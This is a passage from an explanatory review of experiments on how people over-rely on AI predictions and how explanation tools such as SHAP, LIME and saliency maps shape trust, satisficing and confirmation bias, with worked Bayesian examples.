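An explanation may not help even when it lets people verify the AI's answer. Before the mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues had begun two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. Fok and Weld count similar question-answering as verifiable. The researchers saw no large effect, stopped both studies early, and concluded that even the longer passages, of five paragraphs, were too easy to skim. If so, the highlights saved people little effort. Among people who worked on the longer passages without highlights, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other described skimming, scanning or searching.

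That reading is sensible, but it exposes a weakness in the cost-benefit model. If researchers decide how much effort a task takes only after seeing whether explanations helped, any result can fit the model. The mazes are a better test because the researchers set their sizes in advance and registered most of their predictions. Even there, they suggested afterwards that the medium mazes had not been hard enough.

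The model also makes it less clear what should count as overreliance. Fok and Weld propose separate terms for reliance judged by its outcome and reliance judged as a strategy. An officer who accepts 100 scores from an AI that is right 80% of the time makes 20 mistakes, which count against her when her reliance is judged by its outcome. Accepting every score may still be her best strategy if the effort of each check is valued at more than 0.15.

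### Settling for a good-enough answer

In the cost-benefit model, people compare the available strategies and pick the best. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, thought that people seldom have the information or the mental capacity to do this. In his account, known as bounded rationality, they satisfice, meaning they stop at the first answer that seems good enough. Someone who orders the top-rated dish in a delivery app without reading the rest of the menu is satisficing.

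In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanation tools encourage satisficing among machine-learning practitioners. They recruited 119 practitioners through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists. Each participant explored a model that predicted income from US census data, answered five multiple-choice questions about it and received a $25 gift card.

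One group had static charts from a GAM, and another had static charts from SHAP. Two others had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, that let them filter the data or edit a person's details and see whether the prediction changed. The control group had a model but no explanation tool, and had to find or write code for most of the charts they wanted. All groups could click for hints.

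| | Control | GAM | SHAP | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Right answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Chose an option classed as plausible | 39% | 58% | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Self-rated effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

People with explanation tools answered much faster and less accurately. Kaur and colleagues had hoped that interactive features would encourage users to explore and think. Users of the interactive tools reported more effort than users of the static charts but were no more accurate. Some complained of too many clicks, colours and toggles. The researchers concluded that people with static charts satisficed because the charts were easy to read, while those with interactive tools did so out of frustration.

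How far the results support that conclusion depends on the answer options. Each question had five:

- a right answer;
- a right answer that people could also reach by a common assumption about income;
- a wrong answer that looked right at a glance at the chart;
- a wrong answer that matched a common assumption about income;
- an answer that was simply wrong.

The researchers classed the middle three as plausible and wrote them partly from their own assumptions, favouring those that practitioners had mentioned most often in pilot studies.

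One question showed a person's feature values and a chart of their contributions, with the prediction cropped out, and asked what the model had predicted and why. In both right answers, the model had predicted a high income, and one of them included the reason that the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. The option that looked right at a glance was that the model had predicted a low income because its starting value, shown on the chart as the intercept, was strongly negative. The option based on an assumption was that it had predicted a low income because the person had never married. The simply wrong option was that the negative contributions outweighed the positive ones. The control group saw the chart only if they clicked for the hint.

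With these options, someone who picked at random would choose a plausible one 60% of the time and a right one 40% of the time. All four groups with tools came close to both figures. The GAM users chose the simply wrong option in only 10% of their answers, half the rate expected from guessing, so they were not merely guessing. The other three groups' answers are hard to distinguish from guessing. Kaur and colleagues stress that satisficers do not choose at random, so the participants' choice of plausible options is weak evidence of satisficing here.

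The extra mistakes support the same conclusion. By the paper's counts, plausible but wrong options made up 35% of the control group's answers and 43% of the tool users' answers, while simply wrong options made up 6% and 15%. More than half of the additional errors were therefore choices that the researchers had not designed to be tempting, although the simply wrong option in the example might appeal to anyone who misjudged the bars' lengths.

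The difference in time is ambiguous too. Control participants wrote code and read documentation far more often, so they probably spent some of their time producing charts that the other groups already had. Their times also varied widely, with an average of 19.7 minutes and a standard deviation of 17.3, so some of them must have finished much sooner than average. The abstract's claim that people spent "5x less time" with the tools is based on averages and would not hold for many pairs of individuals.

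Writing code may also have taught the control group something about the data, in which case the tools did harm by sparing people that exercise, whatever standard those people set for a good-enough answer. Less patient people may also have abandoned the control task, leaving a more diligent group. The researchers had worried about this and added the hints partly to prevent it.

The participants' comments fit satisficing better than their answers do. People with static charts wrote that they had understood everything quickly and that the charts agreed with what "common sense would suggest". The gift card did not depend on accuracy, so the cost-benefit model would also predict quick answers.

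### Effort or a feeling of rightness

The cost-benefit and dual-process accounts both attribute overreliance to a lack of effortful thinking, and both predict that the forcing functions Buçinca and colleagues tested will reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that, on the cost-benefit view, forcing functions do this by making it take more effort to accept the AI's answer.

Both accounts also imply that people with a high need for cognition will check more, either because they think more readily or because thinking takes them less effort. The maze results were mixed. In hard mazes, need for cognition did not clearly change how much the highlighted routes helped. An exploratory analysis of the medium mazes suggested that the routes made less difference to high scorers, perhaps because they were already checking.

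The accounts make different predictions about explanations that are easy to read. If ease strengthens the feeling of rightness, a clearer explanation should lead people to check less and accept more errors, but if people weigh effort against reward, it should lead them to check more. The maze results support the second prediction, since people accepted fewer errors with highlighted routes than with written ones. The results from Kaur and colleagues fit the first prediction better. People who rated their tools as more usable reported less effort and used fewer hints, and people with easy-to-read charts gave worse answers than those who had no tool.

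The type of explanation may account for this difference. If a highlighted route goes through a wall, people can see the error at a glance. A SHAP chart can also suggest an answer at a glance, but it gives little sign of whether that answer is right. A clearer chart can therefore make it easier to settle on an answer without making the answer easier to check.

Rewards could also help distinguish the two accounts. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, higher pay should make them check more. But if an answer already feels right, they may see no reason to check it, however much they would earn for a correct answer. The 50-cent bonus reduced overreliance, but few people can have a strong intuition about which exit leads out of a maze of 2,500 squares. Problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem, would make a better test. Shaw and Nave paid people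 for solving such problems but also gave them feedback, so the effect of the pay can't be separated from that of the feedback.

The two accounts may also describe the same decision at different levels. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people subconsciously weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, which sounds like a fast judgement about whether checking is worthwhile. That judgement depends on how accurate people believe the AI to be. Suppose a loan officer would be right 95% of the time if she checked, and she believes the model is right 94% of the time when it is actually right 80% of the time. She expects checking to improve her accuracy by 1 percentage point when it would actually improve it by 15, so she will skip it even if she judges the effort and the reward correctly.

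## Comparing the model's explanation with one's own

A loan officer may not learn for years whether an applicant repaid, so she has little feedback on a model's accuracy. She can still compare its SHAP chart with her own idea of why people default. If the longest bar stands for missed payments, and she would have blamed missed payments too, the model may seem more accurate to her than it is.

The matching heuristic means judging an explanation by how closely it resembles the one you would have given. It works fairly well for guessing what answer a model has given, but is much less reliable for deciding whether that answer is right.

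### Guessing the AI's answer

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) turned the heuristic into a formula. They propose that people start by assuming the AI will decide as they would. When people see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn for each possible answer and shift their belief towards the answer whose map looks more similar.

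The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. For an image x, a saliency map e and a label c, a person's belief that the AI chose c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)

Here P(c | x) is the prior, the person's belief before seeing the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is the probability that the person would have given this map as the explanation for that label. The sum runs over all the labels under consideration, so that the beliefs add up to 1. The likelihood depends on how similar the AI's map is to the person's own:

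p(e | c, x) ∝ exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

Similarity is 1 for two maps with the same pattern of highlights and 0 for two that don't overlap. The number λ sets how fast the likelihood falls as the maps diverge. Yang and colleagues took the exponential curve from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed in 1987 that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less alike.

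One of their examples is a photograph that people expected the AI to label "toaster", when it had actually chosen "quill". With invented numbers and λ = 5, the calculation goes like this:

| | Quill | Toaster |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before seeing the map | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Similarity to the person's own map | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| exp(−5(1 − similarity)) | 0.368 | 0.030 |
| Belief × likelihood | 0.110 | 0.021 |
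| Belief after seeing the map | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The change in belief depends only on the difference between the two similarities. If the AI's map had a similarity of 0.1 to both of the person's own maps, belief in "quill" would stay at 0.30. A real user might well decide from such a map that the AI was broken, but the formula cannot represent that conclusion.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which an image classifier had mislabelled. Participants saw each photograph with two labels, one true and one false, and guessed which one the classifier had chosen. Forty-one people guessed without a map and 46 with one. In a separate experiment, 65 people marked the relevant part of each photograph for the true label and 72 did so for the false one. The researchers averaged these drawings to estimate the maps people would have given.

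Without a saliency map, participants guessed that the AI had chosen the true label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only 34% of the photographs. This fits equally well with the idea that people expect the AI to agree with them and the idea that they expect it to be accurate, because the photographs were easy for people and their own answers were usually the true ones. Maps raised the share of correct guesses by about 14 percentage points for photographs the AI had mislabelled, but seem to have lowered it slightly for those it had labelled correctly.

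Across the photographs, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants' success at guessing the AI's label. That figure overstates the support for the theory, because the researchers took the prior for each photograph from people who had guessed without a map. Those guesses alone would predict a good deal about what other people guess with a map.

A better test is to remove or alter part of the formula. Yang and colleagues tried three such versions, known as ablations. One dropped the likelihood, so the map made no difference. Another compared the maps by their raw pixel-by-pixel difference, a less natural measure for people. The last replaced the exponential curve with one that does not fall steadily as the maps diverge. All three predicted people's guesses less accurately than the full formula, though the raw pixel difference came close. The version with the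 replacement curve did about as badly as the one that ignored the map.

The drawings are a weak point because people were imagining an explanation only when the label was false. In that case, they had to enclose the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to. For true labels, the instructions just asked them to enclose the object.

The theory predicts which label people think the AI chose, not whether they think that label is right. This distinction hardly matters for a photograph of a toaster, since anyone who concludes that the AI chose "quill" can see that it was wrong. A loan officer can't see so easily whether a model is right. If the chart convinces her that the model reasons as she does, concluding that it is right about this applicant still requires a further inference.

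### From a familiar reason to a right answer

How much support that step has depends on how often wrong answers come with plausible explanations. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanation looks plausible in 90% of the cases it gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong. Out of 100 cases:

| | Plausible explanation | Implausible explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
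| AI wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Of the 86 answers with plausible explanations, 72 are right, or about 84%. The officer would have been 80% sure without reading the explanation, so a plausible one should raise her confidence by about four percentage points. She is overrating it if her confidence rises much more than that.

An implausible explanation is a stronger signal, but the AI is still right in 8 of those 14 cases (57%). If there are only two possible answers and she rejects the AI's answer whenever its explanation is implausible, she is right in 72 + 6 = 78 cases, compared with 72 + 8 = 80 if she always accepts it.

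A match is good evidence when wrong answers seldom look plausible. If only 20% of wrong answers looked plausible, the chance that an answer with a plausible explanation was right would rise to 95%, and rejecting the implausible ones would bring her accuracy to 88%. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues come close to the ideal, because every wrong route went through a wall.

Outside mazes, comparing the model's explanation with one's own can reveal errors only if the explanation is faithful and the user's own reasons are good. An unfaithful explanation may look much the same whatever the model has computed, and some tools draw sensible-looking saliency maps even for models that have learnt nothing. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) make the point about users' reasons in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, using a distinction from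 earlier theoretical work. A feature attribution shows how the model decides, but to spot an error, the user has to know how the decision ought to be made.

It should also have been possible for the two explanations to differ. If a bank trains its model on its officers' past decisions, an officer who finds her own reasons on the chart has learnt that the model imitates officers well, but not that the officers were right. If she looked at the chart before thinking about the application, she may also be mistaken in believing that she would have named missed payments herself.

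### How convincing wrong predictions look

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, measured the percentages needed for this calculation. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 crowd workers, on explanations of image classifiers. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The photographs showed birds of 200 species or, in some studies, everyday objects. Participants did not see the name of the predicted species or object, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew about it.

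GradCAM produces a saliency map for an existing model. BagNet is a model that adds up evidence from small patches of the photograph, so its map shows the sums it used. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, known as prototypes. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to the results, assuming a model that is right 80% of the time.

| | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Chance that a believed prediction is right |
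|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 81% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 84% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 85% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 81% |
| GradCAM, objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 84% |
| BagNet, objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 80% |

On average, participants believed about 60% of the wrong predictions. Even with the best of these tools, finding an explanation convincing would justify only about five percentage points of extra confidence. Participants still wanted a model without explanations to be between 6.2% and 10.9% more accurate, depending on the stakes, before they would prefer it to one with explanations.

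In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. When the model had identified the bird correctly, participants picked the right option 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, they picked the right option 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

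Kim and colleagues also asked GradCAM users which of the four options the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, users identified its choice 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they identified the correct species. People could learn something from the maps about the model's choice, as Yang and colleagues' theory would lead us to expect, but almost nothing about the bird's species.

The results don't show that people believed the predictions because the model's explanations matched their own. Kim and colleagues describe the belief in wrong predictions as confirmation bias, but the participants had little to confirm, since few people could say what distinguishes one of 200 bird species from another, and nobody could draw their own map for a species without knowing which one it was. Participants' confidence in a prediction was also almost uncorrelated with how well the GradCAM highlights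 fell on the object in the photograph. If people were comparing the maps with the obvious human one, an outline of the bird, they should have trusted predictions with well-placed highlights more. A general readiness to believe a prediction that comes with an explanation would account for the results just as well.

The figures for the prototype models need to be read with some caution. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people give unreliably, and hides the numerical scores that these models use. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. ProtoTree has 511 decision points, for example, and participants judged only the final two on the path to a prediction. Still, participants' ratings of how similar two image parts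 were evidently differed from ProtoTree's scores, with a correlation of only 0.06.

### Highlights by people and by machines

If people judge explanations by how closely they resemble their own, they should prefer explanations from other people. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested this with questions about short passages from a standard reading-comprehension dataset. They had 40 people answer questions and either explain their answers in words or highlight the text that supported them. Two explanation tools produced saliency maps for a language model's answers to the same kind of question. The machine maps covered only about a fifth of what people had highlighted, and their highlights were scattered across the passage. To make the machine maps look more human, the researchers kept only the 15 highest-scoring words in each.

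A further 136 people judged whether each of eight answers was right. Four of the answers were wrong. The researchers told all the participants that the answers and explanations came from an AI. Each person saw one type of explanation or none.

| | Rated helpfulness | Judged the answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | Higher | 72% |
| AI's answer highlighted in the passage | Higher | 72% |
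| Machine map (conservative LRP) | Lower | 73% |
| Machine map (integrated gradients) | Lower | 81% |
| No explanation | – | 79% |

Human highlights scored 1.2 points higher for helpfulness, on a five-point scale, than integrated gradients maps, but they didn't make people more accurate. The differences in the last column could all be chance, and with only 15 or 16 people per group, the study could have missed modest effects in either direction.

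Participants rated human highlights above those from integrated gradients when the answer was right, but not clearly so when it was wrong. Pafla and colleagues think this suggests that people share a sense of which words should stand out, and rate highlights more favorably when they match it. They call this tendency "explanation confirmation bias" and report showing it themselves. When they inspected the machine highlights before the study, they thought well of those that marked the words they would have chosen and were frustrated by the rest.

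The experiment doesn't establish that account, although it is believable. Nobody asked the 136 judges which words they would have highlighted, so there is no measure of how well any map matched their own choices. Marking only the AI's answer in the passage scored about as well as the human highlights. The judges may have liked both because the marked words led them quickly to the relevant sentence. They took less time with these highlights than with integrated gradients.

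Participants who trusted the AI more also judged its answers less accurately (a correlation of −0.38). But half the answers were wrong, which favored anyone inclined to doubt, and the correlation might shrink or reverse with a more accurate model. Across all the groups, including those given written explanations, people accepted 515 of the 544 right answers and 261 of the 544 wrong ones. At those rates, if the AI were 80% accurate, about 89% of the answers they accepted would be right. This is better than the result for any tool in HIVE, probably because participants could read the passage.

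### Listening to people decide

Ratings and acceptance rates don't show whether the match itself persuades people. Chen and colleagues came closer to an answer by having 26 people think aloud. Half of them guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed someone's profession from a short biography. They worked through 16 cases without AI help, then saw the same cases again with an AI's answer, which was right for ten. Eight cases came with feature attributions from LIME, a tool that approximates the model near a given case with a simple linear model. The other eight came with the two most similar cases from the training data, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

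People drew on intuitions about the answer, about which features matter, and about what AI systems are bad at. One participant, reading about a truck driver, said that hauling goods for a private company pays well and that he was going to "ignore the AI prediction". People who already strongly agreed with the AI sometimes accepted its answer without looking at the explanation.

In 18 cases, participants who had answered correctly on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing a feature attribution. According to the paper, they agreed with the explanation in only six of these cases. In eight, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway. The numbers are small, and the sample was mostly highly educated people with machine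 learning experience. Still, the results suggest that agreement with the explanation accounts for a minority of harmful switches, and that uncertainty about one's own answer matters at least as much.

Participants also sometimes created a match themselves by reinterpreting the case. One person saw that the AI had predicted "professor" while highlighting medical words, realised that the subject "could be medical professor", and accepted both the answer and the explanation. Others decided what kind of engineer someone must be, then judged how much the job should count. If people adjust their reading of a case until the explanation makes sense, almost any explanation can end up resembling their own.

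The similar cases worked better than the attributions.

| | Alone | Feature attributions | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Profession | 60% | 64% | 71% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw feature attributions did worse than they had on their own, although the evidence for this is weaker in the income task than in the profession task. People who saw similar cases as the explanation did about as well as they had on their own. Nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so part of the harm may have come from the answer itself.

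Similar cases gave people direct evidence of the AI's mistakes. Sometimes the AI had been wrong on both similar cases, and most participants treated this as a warning. According to the paper's breakdown, this happened on 23 of the 78 occasions when the AI was wrong and on none of the 130 when it was right, and people reached the right answer on 20 of the 23. The attributions also contained a warning, since bars or highlights that nearly cancelled out were about three times as common when the AI was wrong. Few people remarked on it, as they were busy checking whether they agreed with the weights.

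### When the reasons look wrong

People who judge by resemblance will also reject correct answers when the reasons differ from those they would have given. This may be the more serious mistake. A model trained on many thousands of loans is most useful when it has found a pattern that officers have missed, and its explanation is then bound to look odd to them.

Chen and colleagues saw a little of this. When participants had been right alone and the AI was also right, they still ended up with the wrong answer on 6 of 95 occasions if the explanation was a feature attribution, mostly after objecting to a detail such as the exact weight of a feature. This never happened on the 88 occasions when the explanation showed similar cases. Participants who had been wrong alone also rejected the AI's right answer on 10 of 35 occasions with feature attributions, mostly because it went against their own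 view of the case.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected advice in hiring, in a larger experiment than Chen and colleagues'. They had 218 people read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, a system gave a suitability score from 0 to 100%, and participants then gave their own. Three of the system's scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had contributed to the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well, so that one applicant's above-average grade, for example, counted heavily against them.

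After each applicant, participants rated how well the system's score matched what they had expected. Scores that were too low surprised them more than accurate ones (3.36 versus 2.74 on a five-point scale), and they trusted the system less after seeing a score that was too low. Their own scores differed from the system's by about 27 points when the system was wrong and 15 when it was accurate.

Hunsicker and colleagues hoped the charts would make errors more noticeable, because a careful reader could compare the bars with the CV on the same page. But the charts did not make the low scores any more surprising, and people who saw the charts stayed closer to those scores than people who didn't. They should have been able to tell that the bars were wrong from their own sense of what a good grade is worth, so either they didn't make the comparison or it had little effect on their judgment.

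In the researchers' statistical model, surprise accounts for all of the loss of trust and part of the tendency to depart from wrong scores. They gave surprise this central role only after registering their plans. They also asked participants about surprise just after the participants had scored the applicant themselves. Someone who had just given a very different score would naturally call the system's score unexpected, so disagreement may have produced the reported surprise.

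Participants also moved away from accurate scores. The more unexpected they found these scores, the less they trusted the system (a correlation of −0.68) and the further their own scores were from the system's (0.59). "Accurate" here means close to the average opinion of six graduate students in a pilot study, so participants who disagreed may have had good reason to, and were not necessarily rejecting good advice because it was unfamiliar. They were also surprised by the score rather than by the reasons for it.

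Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may be right to challenge people's expectations, and that they did not study this. A proper test would keep the AI's answer right and vary only whether people would have thought of its reasons themselves. It would also have to run long enough to show whether people come to accept strange reasons after seeing them prove right.

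## How confirmation bias shapes what people learn from explanations

Whether people come to accept a model's unfamiliar reasons depends on how they treat evidence against their own reasons. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed decades of experiments on how people favour their own beliefs when they search for, interpret and weigh evidence. He used the term "confirmation bias" only for people who do this unintentionally, not for someone like a lawyer who builds a case on purpose.

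### Which explanations people look at

The best-known experiment on how people search for evidence is Wason's *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. Many guessed something like "numbers going up by two", tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, heard "yes" every time and announced their guess. The rule was any three numbers in ascending order. A student who had tried 1, 2, 3 would have found out that the guess was too narrow.

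Klayman and Ha partly defended the students in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). Trying cases where you expect a "yes" is often a good way to find out that you are wrong. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers below 20", a student who tried 20, 22, 24 would have heard "no". The strategy fails in his task because every set that fits the narrow guess also fits the broader rule.

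A loan officer can make the same mistake with SHAP charts. Suppose she thinks the model marks people down for missed loan payments, when it marks them down for any late bill. If she opens only the charts of applicants who missed loan payments, every chart will fit her belief. To discover that other late bills also count, she has to open the chart of someone with a clean loan record.

People may not look at an explanation at all. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, gave people scenarios involving an automated text classifier and asked what kind of explanation they would want. One group chose from a list, and the other answered in their own words. When the output was what they expected, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted to know which features of the input had led to it. When the output was unexpected, the multiple-choice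 group agreed less on what they wanted, and the free-text answers slightly favoured an account of the system's internal workings.

Checking explanations only when a decision is surprising is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes people miss the errors they share with a model. If the officer and the model would both turn down an applicant because of her postcode, the rejection won't surprise the officer, who then won't open the chart that shows how heavily the model weighted the postcode.

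People who ask for explanations only after a surprise aren't searching for support, though. If anything, they will mostly see why the model's output differs from what they expected. What they learn then depends on how they interpret and weigh those reasons. Also, Riveiro and Thill's participants were stating preferences about imagined scenarios, and they may choose differently at work.

### Reading the same evidence in different ways

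In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 students, half supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One found that it did, and the other that it didn't. Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better conducted, although the researchers had varied which research design went with which result. After reading both studies, supporters said they favoured the death penalty more than before, and opponents said they opposed it more.

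The effect extends beyond political causes. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people predict what a study would find before reading a report of it. People whose prediction the report confirmed rated the study's method more highly and found its results more important, interesting, and obvious.

People can also interpret charts to fit their existing beliefs. A loan officer who distrusts young borrowers might see a long bar for age as evidence that the model weighs the right factors, while a colleague might see it as a sign of discrimination. Biased interpretation can make almost any explanation seem to support what a person already believes, whereas the matching heuristic depends on how closely an explanation resembles the person's own.

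In written arguments, a version of this problem is what psychologists call belief bias, which is judging whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" can seem valid because roses are flowers. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers.

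Belief bias can distort tests of explanation tools as well as individual decisions. Researchers often test a tool by asking people to predict a model's output from its explanation. If the model usually gives the answer a sensible person would give, participants can do well by relying on their own beliefs, and the tool will seem effective even if it didn't help them. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tried two remedies in a case study of highlighted text: models of varying quality, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Both make the model's answers harder to guess from common sense. These controls changed the conclusions about which explanation methods worked best.

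People may also judge an explanation more favourably when they like the decision it comes with. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reports experiments in which 438 people saw charts explaining a loan model that was heavily biased towards men. In a test set, the model gave loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women. After each chart, participants said how far they trusted the model, whether they thought it would give them a loan, and whether a refusal would be correct. When they expected a loan or agreed that they should not get one, they trusted the model more (a very large standardised difference of 1.26) and saw less bias in it (−0.98).

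The size of that effect is somewhat uncertain because the study did not assign people to agreeable or disagreeable outcomes. People who say the model would be right to refuse them a loan are nearly saying that they trust it. The result for people who expected a loan is more informative, because a model can approve their applications and still treat women unfairly. But people who trusted the model for other reasons may have been more likely to expect a loan.

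### How unequal weighting adds up

A small bias in weighting can have a large effect if it recurs with every explanation. Suppose an officer is 70% sure that frequent job changes predict default, and reads ten explanations that alternately support and contradict her. Each is twice as likely to appear if it points the right way. In Bayesian terms, it has a likelihood ratio of 2, and she should update like this:

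new odds = old odds × 2 after a supporting explanation, or ÷ 2 after a contrary one

Her odds start at 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or 2.33. Five doublings and five halvings cancel out, so her odds should end where they began. If she gives contrary explanations half their proper weight, each one divides her odds by the square root of 2, about 1.41, instead of by 2. Her odds then end at 2.33 × 32 ÷ 5.66 = 13.2, a belief of about 0.93.

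| Explanations read | Even weighting | Half weight for contrary evidence | A colleague who starts at 0.30 and does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The two officers have read the same ten explanations and now disagree more than before, even though both would truthfully say they had taken the contrary evidence into account.

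### Borrowers and apartments

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) ran two experiments to look for unequal weighting and to find out what people still believed about the features after the explanations were removed.

In the first experiment, 607 people recruited online played an investment game for money. The investor starts with 10 units and sees ten characteristics of a borrower, such as how patient or competitive the borrower is. If she invests, she ends up with 20 units if the borrower repays her and none if the borrower keeps everything. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

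Participants first decided on their own whether to invest in each of ten borrowers. They then did the same for 20 other borrowers with an AI's prediction of whether each would repay, and finally for the first ten again without help. One group also saw LIME bars showing how each of a borrower's characteristics had contributed to the prediction. Participants didn't learn how their investments had turned out until the end. The researchers inferred the weight people gave each characteristic from how strongly it predicted their decisions to invest.

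| | LIME bars | Change in weight while people saw the bars | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strongly against repayment, as people already thought | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strongly for repayment, as people already thought | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost no influence, though people had weighted it most | −45% | No significant change |

The changes are measured against the group that saw predictions without explanations. That group's weights did not change significantly in the long run. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people kept what confirmed their beliefs and dropped what contradicted them.

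Three characteristics are weak evidence for an asymmetry. They also differed in bar length, with long bars where the chart matched people's beliefs and short bars where it contradicted them. Perhaps people simply remember what a chart shows better than what it leaves out.

The explanations also made people's investments worse. Before getting the AI's help, both groups made the more profitable choice about 60% of the time. With its help, the rate was 63.1% for people who saw only predictions and 57.5% for those who also saw explanations. When both groups worked alone again, the rates were 62.7% and 56.5%.

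The damage during the second stage came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, people with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without explanations. The AI's prediction already accounted for the borrower's competitiveness, but people who saw the long negative bar for it seem to have subtracted it again.

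The second experiment measured beliefs directly. In it, 153 people from the German real-estate industry estimated the listing price per square metre of apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the district's share of Green voters (low, average or high). For four apartments, participants set a slider for each feature, from −€2,500 to +€2,500, to show how much it added to or took off the price. They also said how confident they were. They then priced eight more apartments with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values in euros. Finally, they set the sliders again for the first four.

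Without explanations, the sliders moved by about €165 on average, whether or not people had seen the AI's predictions. With explanations, they moved by €299. The researchers treated each later belief as a mixture:

later belief = *a* × earlier belief + (1 − *a*) × SHAP value

Under this model, seeing explanations shifted about a quarter of the weight from the earlier belief to the SHAP value. To test for confirmation bias, Bauer and colleagues classified an explanation as confirming if its SHAP value had the same sign as the earlier belief. For instance, a SHAP value of +€600 for a balcony would confirm the belief that balconies add €100. Their estimates imply the following weights for the SHAP value.

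| Confidence in the earlier belief | Opposite sign | Same sign |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Confident experts learnt less than others from explanations that contradicted their beliefs, but they gave no more weight than others to explanations that agreed with them. For a feature with a SHAP value of +€652, the estimated increase in later belief about its effect is about €290 for a confident expert who already thought the effect was positive, and about €95 for one who thought it was negative.

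The asymmetry across all beliefs is fairly well supported, but the role of confidence is less certain. The figures come from the 59 experts who saw explanations, and only 222 of their beliefs counted as confident. The asymmetry was significant for confident beliefs and not for the others, but the difference between the two groups of beliefs could be due to chance.

### From Frankfurt to Chemnitz

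Bauer and colleagues then had each expert price one more apartment without help. It was in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne had shown that a high share of Green voters raised the price by about €652 per square metre and a low share lowered it by about €613.

| | Low Green share | High Green share | Difference |
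|---|---|---|---|
| No help | €4,752 | €5,231 | €479 |
| Predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 | €2,952 |

People who had seen explanations apparently applied the pattern to a city the AI had told them nothing about. The effect came from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed the most, which fits this interpretation.

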